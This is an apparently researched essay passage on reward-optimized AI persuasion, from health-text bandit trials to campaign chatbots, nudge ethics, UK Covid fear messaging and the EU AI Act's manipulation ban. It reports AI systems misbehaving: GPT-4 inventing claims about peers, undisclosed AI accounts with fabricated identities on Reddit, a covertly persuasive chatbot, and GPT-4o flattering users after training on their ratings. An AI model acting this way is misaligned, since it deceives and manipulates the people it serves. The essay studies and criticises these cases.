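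*The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) looked for a possible side effect in the same trial. Patients rated how well their doctors communicated, for example whether they listened carefully and showed respect. On a scale from 25 to 100, ratings fell by 6.3 points more in the bandit's group than in the group with no daily texts. The plausible range runs from a fall of 13.8 points to a rise of 1.3, so this could easily be chance, and the pandemic was disrupting medical care at the time. But the reward counted only steps, so if the texts had been harming those relationships, that harm would not itself have led the bandit to change them.

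### Rewarding pills

In the other trial, REINFORCE, the reward was taking diabetes medication. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, gave 60 patients electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their pills. For six months, 29 of them also got a daily text. The researchers had written 128 texts that combined five features in different ways:

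- framing, which could be positive (the good results of taking the medication), negative (the consequences of not taking it) or neutral
- feedback on how many days in the past week the patient had taken the pills
- a mention of loved ones
- a reminder or a piece of information
- a question to reflect on

Every day, a Microsoft program predicted which message features would get each patient to take the most pills, then sent a text chosen at random from those with these features. Its reward was the fraction of that day's doses the patient took.

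The program used negative framing often at first and less as the trial went on. Positive framing was uncommon for the first two months, then became more common. So this program moved away from the messages closest to fear appeals.

Patients took 81% of their doses on days with a negatively framed text and 76% on days with a positively framed one, even though the program came to use positive framing more. This difference may not mean that negative framing worked better. The program sent negative texts mostly at the beginning, when patients may have been more careful because the bottles were new, and it may have sent them mostly to patients who were already taking their pills. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that patients differ in what they respond to. Because the messages weren't assigned at random, the trial can't show which framing works better.

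Patients who got texts took 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% for those who got none. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 27.1. Nobody got texts that didn't adapt, so the learning may have added nothing to the effect of a simple daily reminder. In an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients responded equally well to every kind of message.

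Steps walked and pills taken have a big advantage over vaccinations as a training reward because they produce a new result every day. REINFORCE collected more than 5,000 results from 29 people, while a flu campaign gets one per person per season. Daily results let a small clinic train on real behavior instead of clicks. But 5,000 results from 29 people are much less informative than 5,000 results from different people, because they depend heavily on who those 29 people are.

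### What a fixed list prevents

Both programs could only choose from texts that people had written in advance, so neither could generate a false statistic or deadline. Patients commented on DIAMANTE's texts while the researchers were designing them. DIAMANTE also limited delivery to four time slots between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so its software could not have learned to text tired patients in the middle of the night.

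A list of approved texts doesn't prevent bad targeting, though, because reviewers who approve a text for patients in general haven't necessarily approved it for each patient the software might pick. The DIAMANTE bandit had access to each patient's depression score, and its list included criticism. If the patients with the highest scores had walked further after being told "You can do better!", the reward would have favored sending them that text again. The trial collected patients' answers about their mood every week, but the reward didn't include them. There is no sign that the software targeted depressed patients with criticism. The overall share of texts with praise or criticism fell slightly, but criticism could still have risen for a few people.

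### Letting a language model write the texts

In the study by Song and colleagues, a bandit chose the kind of message and GPT-4 Turbo wrote it. Participants also preferred benefits to warnings here, rating messages about the benefits of exercise 3.74 out of 5 on average and messages about the downsides of inactivity 2.93. Because the reward was the rating, a bandit left running would have sent fewer and fewer warnings. The ratings can't show whether warnings would have got people walking.

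About 43% of the messages in the study concerned benefits, though there were four kinds to choose from. The bandit caused only some of this imbalance. In two of the five systems, the language model chose the kind of message without any training on the ratings. Its default tendencies or its instructions probably account for part of the imbalance. A developer who looked only at the outgoing messages could mistake this for drift caused by the reward, so it's important to record what a model writes before training starts.

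The generated texts were more personal than the templates. The template about inactivity warned of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. For one participant, the language model instead used a daily note to generate a message about how good the walks to and from campus had felt and the risk of losing that. This message is gentler, but nobody could have reviewed it beforehand, and a system with access to such notes could just as easily use a participant's worries.

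Some of the texts also contained mild fabrications. One participant received a message saying that many peers were finding ways to stay active despite busy schedules. This may well be true, but the model's input had no information about peers, only that person's answers and daily note. The fabrication came from the model's instructions, not from training on responses, because they included a human-written template saying that many others in the group were meeting their walking goals.

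High ratings didn't clearly translate into motivation. Only 28 people completed matching questionnaires at the start and end. By the end, they felt less guilty about not exercising but also agreed somewhat more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of questions, and the second questionnaire coincided with final exams.

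Song and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of sleep by Wang and colleagues, which combined a bandit algorithm with a language-model chatbot to send motivational messages. Engagement and health outcomes were better than with a system that didn't adapt. In simulation, the worst results came from models that developers retrained on the audience's reactions. DIAMANTE and REINFORCE had no language model, and Song and colleagues left theirs unchanged throughout, so none of these three trials shows what such retraining would do with real patients.

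### Political emails and the role of testing

Political fundraisers can see within hours who opened an email and who donated, and they have a strong incentive to use this information. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. They measured six tactics for getting people to open an email.

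Three of the tactics deceive people through how an email appears in the inbox. For example, a sender can format the "from" line so that a mass mailing looks like part of an existing conversation. The median active sender used such tactics in 5% of its emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or pressure people to open the email, without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used these 37% of the time. Some emails also made misleading claims in the body, such as that a donor would match each contribution.

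The researchers signed up from different places in the United States, compared the emails they received, and found that senders were trying out different versions of the same email. This is evidence that campaigns refine these tactics through A/B testing. The testing probably contributed to making the emails manipulative, because if a misleading "from" line gets more opens, a sender who keeps the winning version will keep that line.

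But the emails alone can't establish this. Mathur and colleagues could see the versions but not their open rates, so they couldn't check whether the manipulative versions did better. Campaigns also copy one another and hire the same consultants, so a tactic could spread without testing. And a test can only favor a misleading line that someone has already written. Better evidence would be a sender's complete test records, showing every version, its results and what the sender did next. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning some campaigns to test their emails and others not to.

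A list of human-written messages protects the audience only if the people who approve the list want to protect them. In both the health trials and political fundraising, people wrote nearly all the messages, and senders could read them before they went out. That review kept false claims out of DIAMANTE's messages, but it evidently didn't keep them out of the fundraising emails, because the people approving those emails wanted donations and were willing to mislead to get them.

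Language models now write some of this material. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for the American left, describes AI use in the California primary as mostly behind the scenes in *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026). Campaigns used AI for fundraising copy, among other things, and a survey mentioned in the debrief found that 87% of campaigners and strategists use it every day. Because a model can write many more versions to test than a human copywriter can, it could speed up whatever effect testing was already having on fundraising emails, even if nobody trains the model on the results.

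### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns also let language models talk to voters directly. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies involved, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of 100 by July 2026. Its chatbots draw only on a candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The users include Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

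Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. This first text is meant to get a reply and contains no argument for the candidate, so any evidence has to come later. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a competitor, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those go on to exchange at least ten texts. That works out to between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 people a campaign texts.

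This limits how much the campaign can gain. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot raised a candidate's share of stated votes by 7.2 percentage points. If each of those longer conversations worked as well, the campaign would gain between 0.4 and 1.4 votes per 1,000 people. That could decide a very close race, and the texts are cheap. But people who choose to talk to a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate, which would make the real gain smaller.

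None of these companies describes training a model on votes, and secret ballots would make that impossible. The results they can easily measure are replies and conversation length. Santalucia said some people talk to the company's chatbot "for hours". A system rewarded for long conversations would learn to keep people talking, and flattery or outrage might do this better than a clear answer about the candidate's tax plan.

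Campaigns may also be able to use simulated audiences. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists use AI as a quick substitute for polling, simulating voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war. A campaign could also use the simulation to score draft messages, which would be much like the set-up in which El and Zou's models became more populist.

Outsiders will find these conversations harder to study than the emails. Anyone can sign up for a mailing list and count the misleading subject lines, but each voter has a different conversation with a chatbot. Santalucia said campaigns don't like to publicize their use of the technology, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides texting tools to progressives, told Javaid that the risk of false information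 outweighs the benefits. That is a competitor's opinion, and nobody has published a count of how many false claims these chatbots make.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that overused tactics stop working. Stefanie Party, a voter in Ohio, told Javaid that she sometimes gets five political texts a day, many of them clickbait, and can't tell who is sending them. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that data show political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If she is right, the loss of trust didn't stop the practice, presumably because the harm was spread across all the campaigns.

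### Persuasion that people don't know about

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a controversial field test of AI persuasion on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing that they were AI. The system estimated people's gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored its replies to them. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' draft paper was taken down.

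Users of this forum objected to the hidden automation, the profiling and the accounts' fabricated identities, but not to persuasion itself, since they want people to argue with them. A made-up identity matters more than a made-up detail because it lets a system present an invented experience as testimony. Readers can check a statistic, at least in principle, but they have no way to check a stranger's life story. This kind of narrative appeal would worry a health agency most, since a chatbot could just as easily pose as a parent whose child had nearly died of measles.

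Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a different kind of secrecy, in which people knew they were talking to an AI but didn't know it was trying to persuade them. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

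Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. With this many participants, the smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users in ordinary life.

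This is good evidence against the common fear that chatbots will gradually change people's politics while helping them with something else. On the hidden-influence account, the stealth chatbot was much more manipulative than the open one, but it changed attitudes only about a tenth as much. A system rewarded for changing attitudes would therefore do better by arguing openly, provided it could get people to take part.

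The result is less reassuring about clinics and campaigns. A clinic's chatbot doesn't have to wait for vaccination to come up, because vaccination is the reason for the conversation. The stealth chatbot may also have had few chances to persuade, since most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A chatbot trained to change attitudes might learn to raise the subject itself. A one-point shift, if real, would be valuable to someone who controlled a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

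Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than experiments imply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to it. This lack of evidence counts against very large effects, which people would probably have noticed, but it counts little against effects of a point or two, especially when campaigns keep their use of AI quiet.

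### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI has described a case in which rewards based on real people's reactions seem to have changed a widely used language model. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

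The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made other changes, including fresher data and a new way of using the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company said that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

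This is drift in the strict sense, because OpenAI wanted a more helpful model and nobody asked for one that flattered users. It also closely matches what Williams and colleagues found in 2024, when they trained small models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Their simulation had flaws, but it correctly predicted the direction of the change. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the change came from the ratings, because the company altered several things at once. A system rewarded for vaccinations or signatures also wouldn't necessarily learn to flatter.

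The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later called a mistake. The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured whether users liked the model, and users like flattery.

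The public noticed the flattery within days because people could see it in their own conversations and post examples. Patients who get a slightly misleading text from a clinic are less able to notice the problem, because they see only one version of the message and have no reason to suspect it unless they already know the facts.

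## Nudges and frightening campaigns: the ethical arguments and what audiences accept

In the large vaccination trials, the messages that worked best mostly told people that a dose was waiting for them or suggested a time to get it. These messages are nudges, and philosophers were arguing about nudges well before software began choosing them. The dispute over frightening messages is older, and in Britain it came to center on one phrase in a paper that government advisers wrote the day before the first Covid lockdown.

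The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made nudging famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The examples in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* include reminders, putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, and treating people as organ donors unless they opt out.

### The defense and the main objections

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension plan needs a default for employees who leave the form blank. If the arrangement will sway people anyway, it might as well sway them toward something good for them. A nudge also leaves every option open, since employees enrolled automatically can still opt out.

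Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that leaving people's options open isn't enough. In a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan, which gives employees a choice they didn't have before. The other studies the limits of employees' decision-making and designs a plan that uses those limits to raise contributions. Hausman and Welch think the second employer is taking advantage of "psychological foibles", even if the employees end up richer. *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich, 2015) quotes their broader worry that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". An employee who stays in the plan because she never thought about leaving hasn't exercised much control, even though she was free to leave.

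Another objection concerns whose goals the nudge serves. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard for a correct one. Mark White argues that planners inevitably use their own standard, because only the person choosing can know whether a choice was bad by his or her own standards. For example, a clinic cannot tell from its records whether a patient who skipped a flu shot forgot, or felt ill after the last one and decided that the risk of flu was worth taking.

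White's argument is weaker when people have already said what they want. Some people who say they will get a flu shot never get around to it, and a reminder helps them do what they had already decided. Nudging is easiest to defend in these cases, and most of the successful vaccine texts probably worked this way. White's argument is much stronger against nudging people who have decided against something or haven't made up their minds.

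Finally, many nudges work unnoticed. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that they "typically work best in the dark". If a school tells students that it rearranged the cafeteria to improve their diet, they may eat as badly as before. A 2011 report from Britain's House of Lords said that how covert a nudge is should be one of the main tests of whether it is defensible. According to the report, telling people directly would be ethically best, but it was enough that a perceptive person could spot the nudge, partly because fuller disclosure might make nudges less effective. That is an awkward reason to tell people less, and experiments can test whether disclosure has that effect.

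### Does disclosure spoil a nudge?

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with advance directives, documents that tell doctors what care to give patients who are too ill to say. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive online. It covered five treatments, including resuscitation and feeding tubes, with an answer to each already ticked. The ticked answers put comfort first for some people and staying alive first for others. Half the participants got a warning about this before they started, and the other half learned about it afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows the average percentage who chose comfort.

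| | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Blank second form, told after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
| Blank second form, warned from the start | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

The warning seems to have weakened the nudge without removing it, though the difference between the two gaps could be chance. Among people who got the warning first, the effect of the ticked answers was statistically significant for only one treatment, dialysis, and for the average of all five. The participants were also unusually well educated, since the researchers recruited alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*. (The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.)

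Other experiments had mostly similar results. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2016) set a default donation toward cutting carbon emissions and told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised donations. Telling participants its purpose, whether or not they were also told about its influence, made no significant difference. The result for mentioning only its influence was inconclusive. *Should I tell you or should I not* reports a survey experiment on organ donation, run with Germany's federal health education agency. It found no sign that being open about a nudge weakened it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, in *‘Fear of the Light’?*, pooled 19 studies that compared open nudges with hidden ones and found no difference in effectiveness, whether the studies were online, in a laboratory or in the field.

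So agencies have little excuse for secrecy, at least with ordinary nudges. Loewenstein and colleagues welcome their result because it means that defaults don't depend on deceit. The people in the third row of the table, however, learned that the researchers had ticked answers for them and that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked. When they chose again on a blank form, the original ticks still shifted their answers by 11 points. Disclosure had ended the secrecy without restoring the control that Hausman and Welch were worried about.

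Some philosophers have argued that nudges must be transparent, because a nudge is acceptable only if people can easily resist it and they can resist only what they can notice. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (2023) rejects this argument. A nudge could be hidden and still resistible. For example, a diner who hates salad will walk past it even without noticing that it was placed at eye level to encourage people to take it. The advance directive study suggests that people can also know about a nudge and still fail to resist it. In the same study, however, about 80% of people chose comfort as their overall goal whichever answer was preselected, presumably because they already had a firm view. Overall goals may not always be this stable, because defaults did change them among seriously ill patients who were filling in real directives.

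### Levy's reply: nudges can be reasons

Most of these objections assume that nudges bypass people's reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy denies this in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. He thinks well-designed nudges usually work by giving people reasons, even if people don't consciously recognize them as reasons.

One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists. Given a description of a patient, 54% said they would order a CT scan. When the description added that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this an irrational bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, and that ignoring it would be odd. A default on a pension form can be evidence in the same way, because employees reasonably take it as a recommendation. Tired people rely on defaults more, which Levy also considers sensible because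 their own judgment is temporarily worse. In his view, a bad default wrongs people much as a lie does, by giving them a bad reason. He also thinks that refusing to nudge can deprive people of a good reason.

A default is weak evidence. It suggests that somebody recommends an option and presumably has reasons for doing so. That may justify a small change of mind, but not much more when there is room on the page to state those reasons. Loewenstein and colleagues had also removed the implied recommendation. Participants who got the warning knew that the ticks depended only on their experimental group, yet the ticks still moved them by 9.5 points.

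Levy can say that a mechanism for picking up recommendations sometimes misfires, as he does about Australian elections, where voters have to number every candidate and some simply number them from top to bottom. One estimate puts this "donkey vote" at 0.7% of the total, enough to decide some seats. Officials draw the order by lot, so being listed first isn't a recommendation. But a designer who uses something because people will misread it as a recommendation isn't giving them a reason.

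Geoff Keeling raised a related objection to Levy's earlier defense of nudges that make people more receptive to evidence. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. This is a fair defense of nudging in general, but it doesn't help a clinic work out whether its own texts threaten autonomy. Parmer (2023) adds in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that even if nudged people reason perfectly well, a designer can count on that reasoning to lead them where the designer wants.

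### When software looks for the nudge that works on each person

The claim that nudging is unavoidable doesn't apply to software that searches for the most effective nudge. A text message has to have some wording, but a clinic doesn't have to find out which wording each patient finds hardest to ignore. It could send everyone the same message, or choose the wording by lot, as Australian officials do with the order of candidates on ballots. Drawing lots is right for ballots because officials shouldn't decide which candidate would be better for the voters.

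Nudges leave people's options open, but a system rewarded for uptake will favor the version that the fewest people refuse, which makes the freedom to refuse less valuable in practice. It is uncertain how far this could go. *Nudgeability* cites several reviews that found only modest effects for every type of nudge, and argues that researchers should ask when and why people are open to nudges. The average effect could be modest even if a few people are very easily swayed, and a personalized system would find those people. There could also be little for it to find, since many patients in the pill-reminder trial responded equally well to every kind of message.

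Personalized messages also don't get the scrutiny that a cafeteria does, where anyone can look at the shelves and complain. The House of Lords' weaker standard, that a perceptive person could spot the nudge, works best when everyone sees the same thing. A woman whose text message mentions her grandson doesn't know that her neighbor's message contained only statistics.

Optimizing messages for uptake weakens Levy's defense most. Suppose a patient gets a flu text that stresses the danger to her heart. She may reasonably infer that her doctor is worried about her heart, and book an appointment because of it. If software chose that emphasis because women her age book more often after reading about heart risks, nobody has made the judgment she is relying on. She is right that the clinic recommends the vaccine, but the emphasis has misled her about her own case. None of the disclosures in the experiments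 by Loewenstein or Bruns and their colleagues included anything like "we chose this wording because it works on people like you", so it isn't clear that nudges of this kind would remain as effective when disclosed as defaults do.

Campbell (2022) takes a more permissive view of nudging by software in *Nudging and Social Media*, arguing that social media companies' nudges to spend more time on their platforms aren't manipulative in principle, and that the problem is what they nudge people toward. By that standard, a vaccination clinic's nudges are easy to defend, since the shot is good for most of its patients. But the standard is too lenient, because a patient with a good reason to refuse gets the same carefully chosen text as everyone else, and the software counts her refusal as a failure to be corrected next time.

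### One patient and a whole population

A doctor who wants a patient to have an operation is supposed to explain the risks and alternatives and let the patient decide. Some people conclude that doctors shouldn't try to persuade patients at all. Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, disagree, and call persuasion an essential part of modern medicine. The Incidental Economist's *Evidence-based persuasion* quotes their verdicts on three kinds of it:

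- Removing a bias is always required. An example would be telling a patient that the flu shot can't cause flu.
- Recommending something and giving evidence for it is usually permissible, though sometimes inappropriate.
- Creating a new bias is normally wrong, though acceptable in rare cases.

A frightening photograph can remove a bias or create one, and it's often hard to tell which it has done. Two critics, Powell and Partin, proposed asking whether a message helps patients make informed decisions that fit their own values. Shaw and Elger (2013) answered in *The role of persuasion-reply* that this had always been their aim and that removing bias was only the first step.

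Public health agencies have usually given themselves more freedom to persuade than doctors have. In *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, Rossi and Yudell (2012) observe that practitioners largely assume persuasion is defensible, although a handful of scholars have questioned it. The best reason for the extra freedom is that some decisions endanger other people. Informed consent is meant to protect patients from doctors who would overrule them for their own good, not to give anyone a right to infect others. A government may order people to stay home during an epidemic, so it seems strange to say that it may not frighten them.

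A good answer to this is that an order is public. People can read it, argue about it in parliament and challenge it in court, and they can think it foolish while obeying it. A campaign that distorts their picture of the danger alters the beliefs they would need in order to object. The argument from protecting others is also narrower than it appears. It applies to measles but not to tetanus, which doesn't spread from person to person. Where it does apply, a message can simply state the danger to others as a reason.

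The aims of persuading and informing conflict in practice. *Potential conflicts between seeking to persuade or seeking to inform* notes that communication meant to increase uptake differs substantially from information meant to help people decide. If an agency admits that the evidence for face masks is uncertain, fewer people may wear them, but hiding the uncertainty makes public debate harder and may make the agency look arbitrary when its advice changes.

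LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* defends some manipulation on different grounds. It discusses an anti-smoking campaign that made impotence look likely and showed remarkably young men as its victims. The essay argues that manipulative methods "are not so bad when they are counter-manipulative", because the information people had before hearing from health agencies wasn't neutral. This is plausible for cigarettes, after decades of advertising, but dangerous as a general rule, because campaigners on any side are likely to believe that their opponents manipulated people first.

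### "Hard-hitting emotional messaging"

In March 2020, SPI-B, a group of behavioral scientists within the British government's scientific advisory system, SAGE, set out ways to get more people to keep their distance from one another. A sentence in the UK government's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) later caused controversy. It said that a substantial number of people still didn't feel personally threatened enough, and that the sense of threat needed to be increased "among those who are complacent, using hard-hitting emotional messaging".

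The advisers rated each option against several criteria. These are their ratings for the options that relied on feelings or social pressure, leaving out practicability and cost, which they rated the same for all five.

| Option | Acceptability | Effectiveness | Side effects | Fairness between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the sense of personal threat | High | High with other options | Could be negative | Uncertain |
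| Increase the sense of responsibility to others | High | High with other options | Positive | Uncertain |
| Present protective actions positively | High | High with other options | Positive | Uncertain |
| Social approval for following the rules | High | Could be high | Positive | Uncertain |
| Social disapproval for breaking them | Uncertain | Could be high with other measures | Could be negative | Could be negative |

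The case for using fear was stronger than it sounds. The danger was real, the virus was spreading fast, and any accurate description of a full intensive care ward would have frightened people. Withholding such facts to spare people worry would also have been paternalistic. The advisers added that messages had to make clear what people could do to reduce the threat, and fear appeals have worked best under this condition in studies of attitudes and intentions. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that the government had asked the Behavioural Insights Team, which advised it on communication, for messages that would convey how serious the virus was without causing panic.

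The case against frightening "complacent" people starts with the paper's own suggestion that they might have been reassured by the low death rate in their age group. A healthy 25-year-old who felt in little personal danger was roughly right, and a message that made him afraid for himself would have made his beliefs less accurate. He may not have realized, though, that he could infect his grandmother. The advisers recommended saying that as well, and rated it as acceptable and effective as fear, with better side effects. Their evidence for raising the sense of threat was also thin. They cited a Hong Kong study in which people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance, but understanding a risk is different from being frightened of it.

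The advisers were more careful about shaming. They suggested only that the government consider using social disapproval, and they warned strongly about scapegoating and victimization. That caution seems right, because a person who stays home out of fear of the neighbors hasn't learned anything about the virus, and the neighbors may well pick on someone who had a good reason to be out. In May 2020, nine behavioral experts led by Chris Bonell argued that punitive and divisive messages would make people less likely to follow the rules, according to Medical Xpress' *Be clear, positive, and targeted, to help public stick to social distancing* (2020).

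The public had no say in this at the time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) is marked not to be shared beyond the government and SAGE participants. The advisers rated frightening messages as highly acceptable after a rapid assessment that combined evidence with their own reasoning. They cited a poll in which 64% of British adults said they would support locking down London, but no poll on whether people were willing to be frightened.

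The paper probably had little effect on the campaigns, though some critics treat the phrase as the blueprint for British policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that the prime minister's director of communications developed the main slogan, "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", with an outside agency and a few political advisers. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that he didn't think the group had any particular involvement with specific campaigns.

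Polling found that 94% of the public had seen and understood the slogan, but it may have worked too well. By May 2020, 56% of construction workers weren't working, although the rules allowed them to. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought the campaign risked keeping domestic abuse victims and seriously ill people at home when they needed to leave. Its separate report on health care said the slogan may have given the impression that hospitals were closed, and so contributed to a fall in attendance, even for heart attacks. Nobody can say how much of that fall the slogan caused, because people were also afraid of catching the virus in hospital. But a system rewarded for keeping people at home would have counted it as a success when someone having a heart attack stayed there.

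David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, was harsher about the next slogan, "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives". He told the Inquiry that it provoked fear and anxiety "but with no clear call to action", which he considered the worst possible combination.

The advisers also wanted messages to fit the person, writing that some people respond to rules, some to duty and some to personal risk. In 2020 this meant running several advertisements at once. Software could now work out which people respond most to fear, and optimizing for uptake would not require checking whether they are the ones in danger.

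### What patients say they accept

*Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients* describes a study of how older women felt about doctors trying to persuade them. Some supported it because it could improve patients' health, and others thought the decision should be the patient's whatever the benefits. The women minded persuasion less when ignoring the advice could lead to serious harm, such as an injury from a fall. They were fairly open to hearing about other patients' experiences, but they rejected guilt trips and scare tactics. One of the researchers concluded that in high-stakes decisions doctors can consider using facts and stories, but not emotional tactics.

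This is useful guidance for a clinic, and it is stricter than the standards many public health campaigns follow. It is also hard to turn into a rule for software, because a story about a patient who ignored her doctor's advice and broke a hip is both another patient's experience and frightening. Doctors may also disagree about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, surveyed medical students partly because little is known about how clinicians weigh a patient's autonomy against the patient's good when they judge whether persuasion is ethical.

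## Rules for AI persuasion and rewards other than uptake

The older women who rejected guilt trips and scare tactics were judging what a doctor may do to a patient, and the law is mostly more permissive than they were. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only where it is likely to cause significant harm, so it probably doesn't ban a false deadline that gets a healthy person to have a flu shot.

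### What the European ban covers

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* breaks the ban into four conditions. A system falls under it only if all four hold:

- A company supplies the AI system, or an organization such as a clinic uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People end up deciding something they otherwise wouldn't have.
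- The decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

As the Commission interprets the word "purposefully", the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative replies earned more reward, even if no person wanted it to. So a clinic whose software began using false deadlines couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had asked for them. The ban has an exception for merely incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions. A similar exception for false statements that a language model makes by accident is much weaker in areas the Commission considers sensitive, such as health, education and elections.

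The third condition draws on consumer law. Regulators only have to prove that a message was likely to change someone's decision, not that it did. They normally consider the average member of the group a system targets, but they can look at one person's situation when the manipulation is highly personalized. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the choice. Accurate information can still distort a decision if the presentation misleads, so one-sided flu statistics could meet this condition even if they are accurate.

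The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability all matter. But the effect on each individual must be significant, which normally rules out bruises and temporary discomfort.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a state health agency may face no fine.

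The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left this ban unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two new bans beside it, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The amended Act still exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. So a developer can train a message-writing system on a simulated audience without coming under the ban, but a clinic whose software learns from real patients can't claim that exemption.

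### A false deadline, condition by condition

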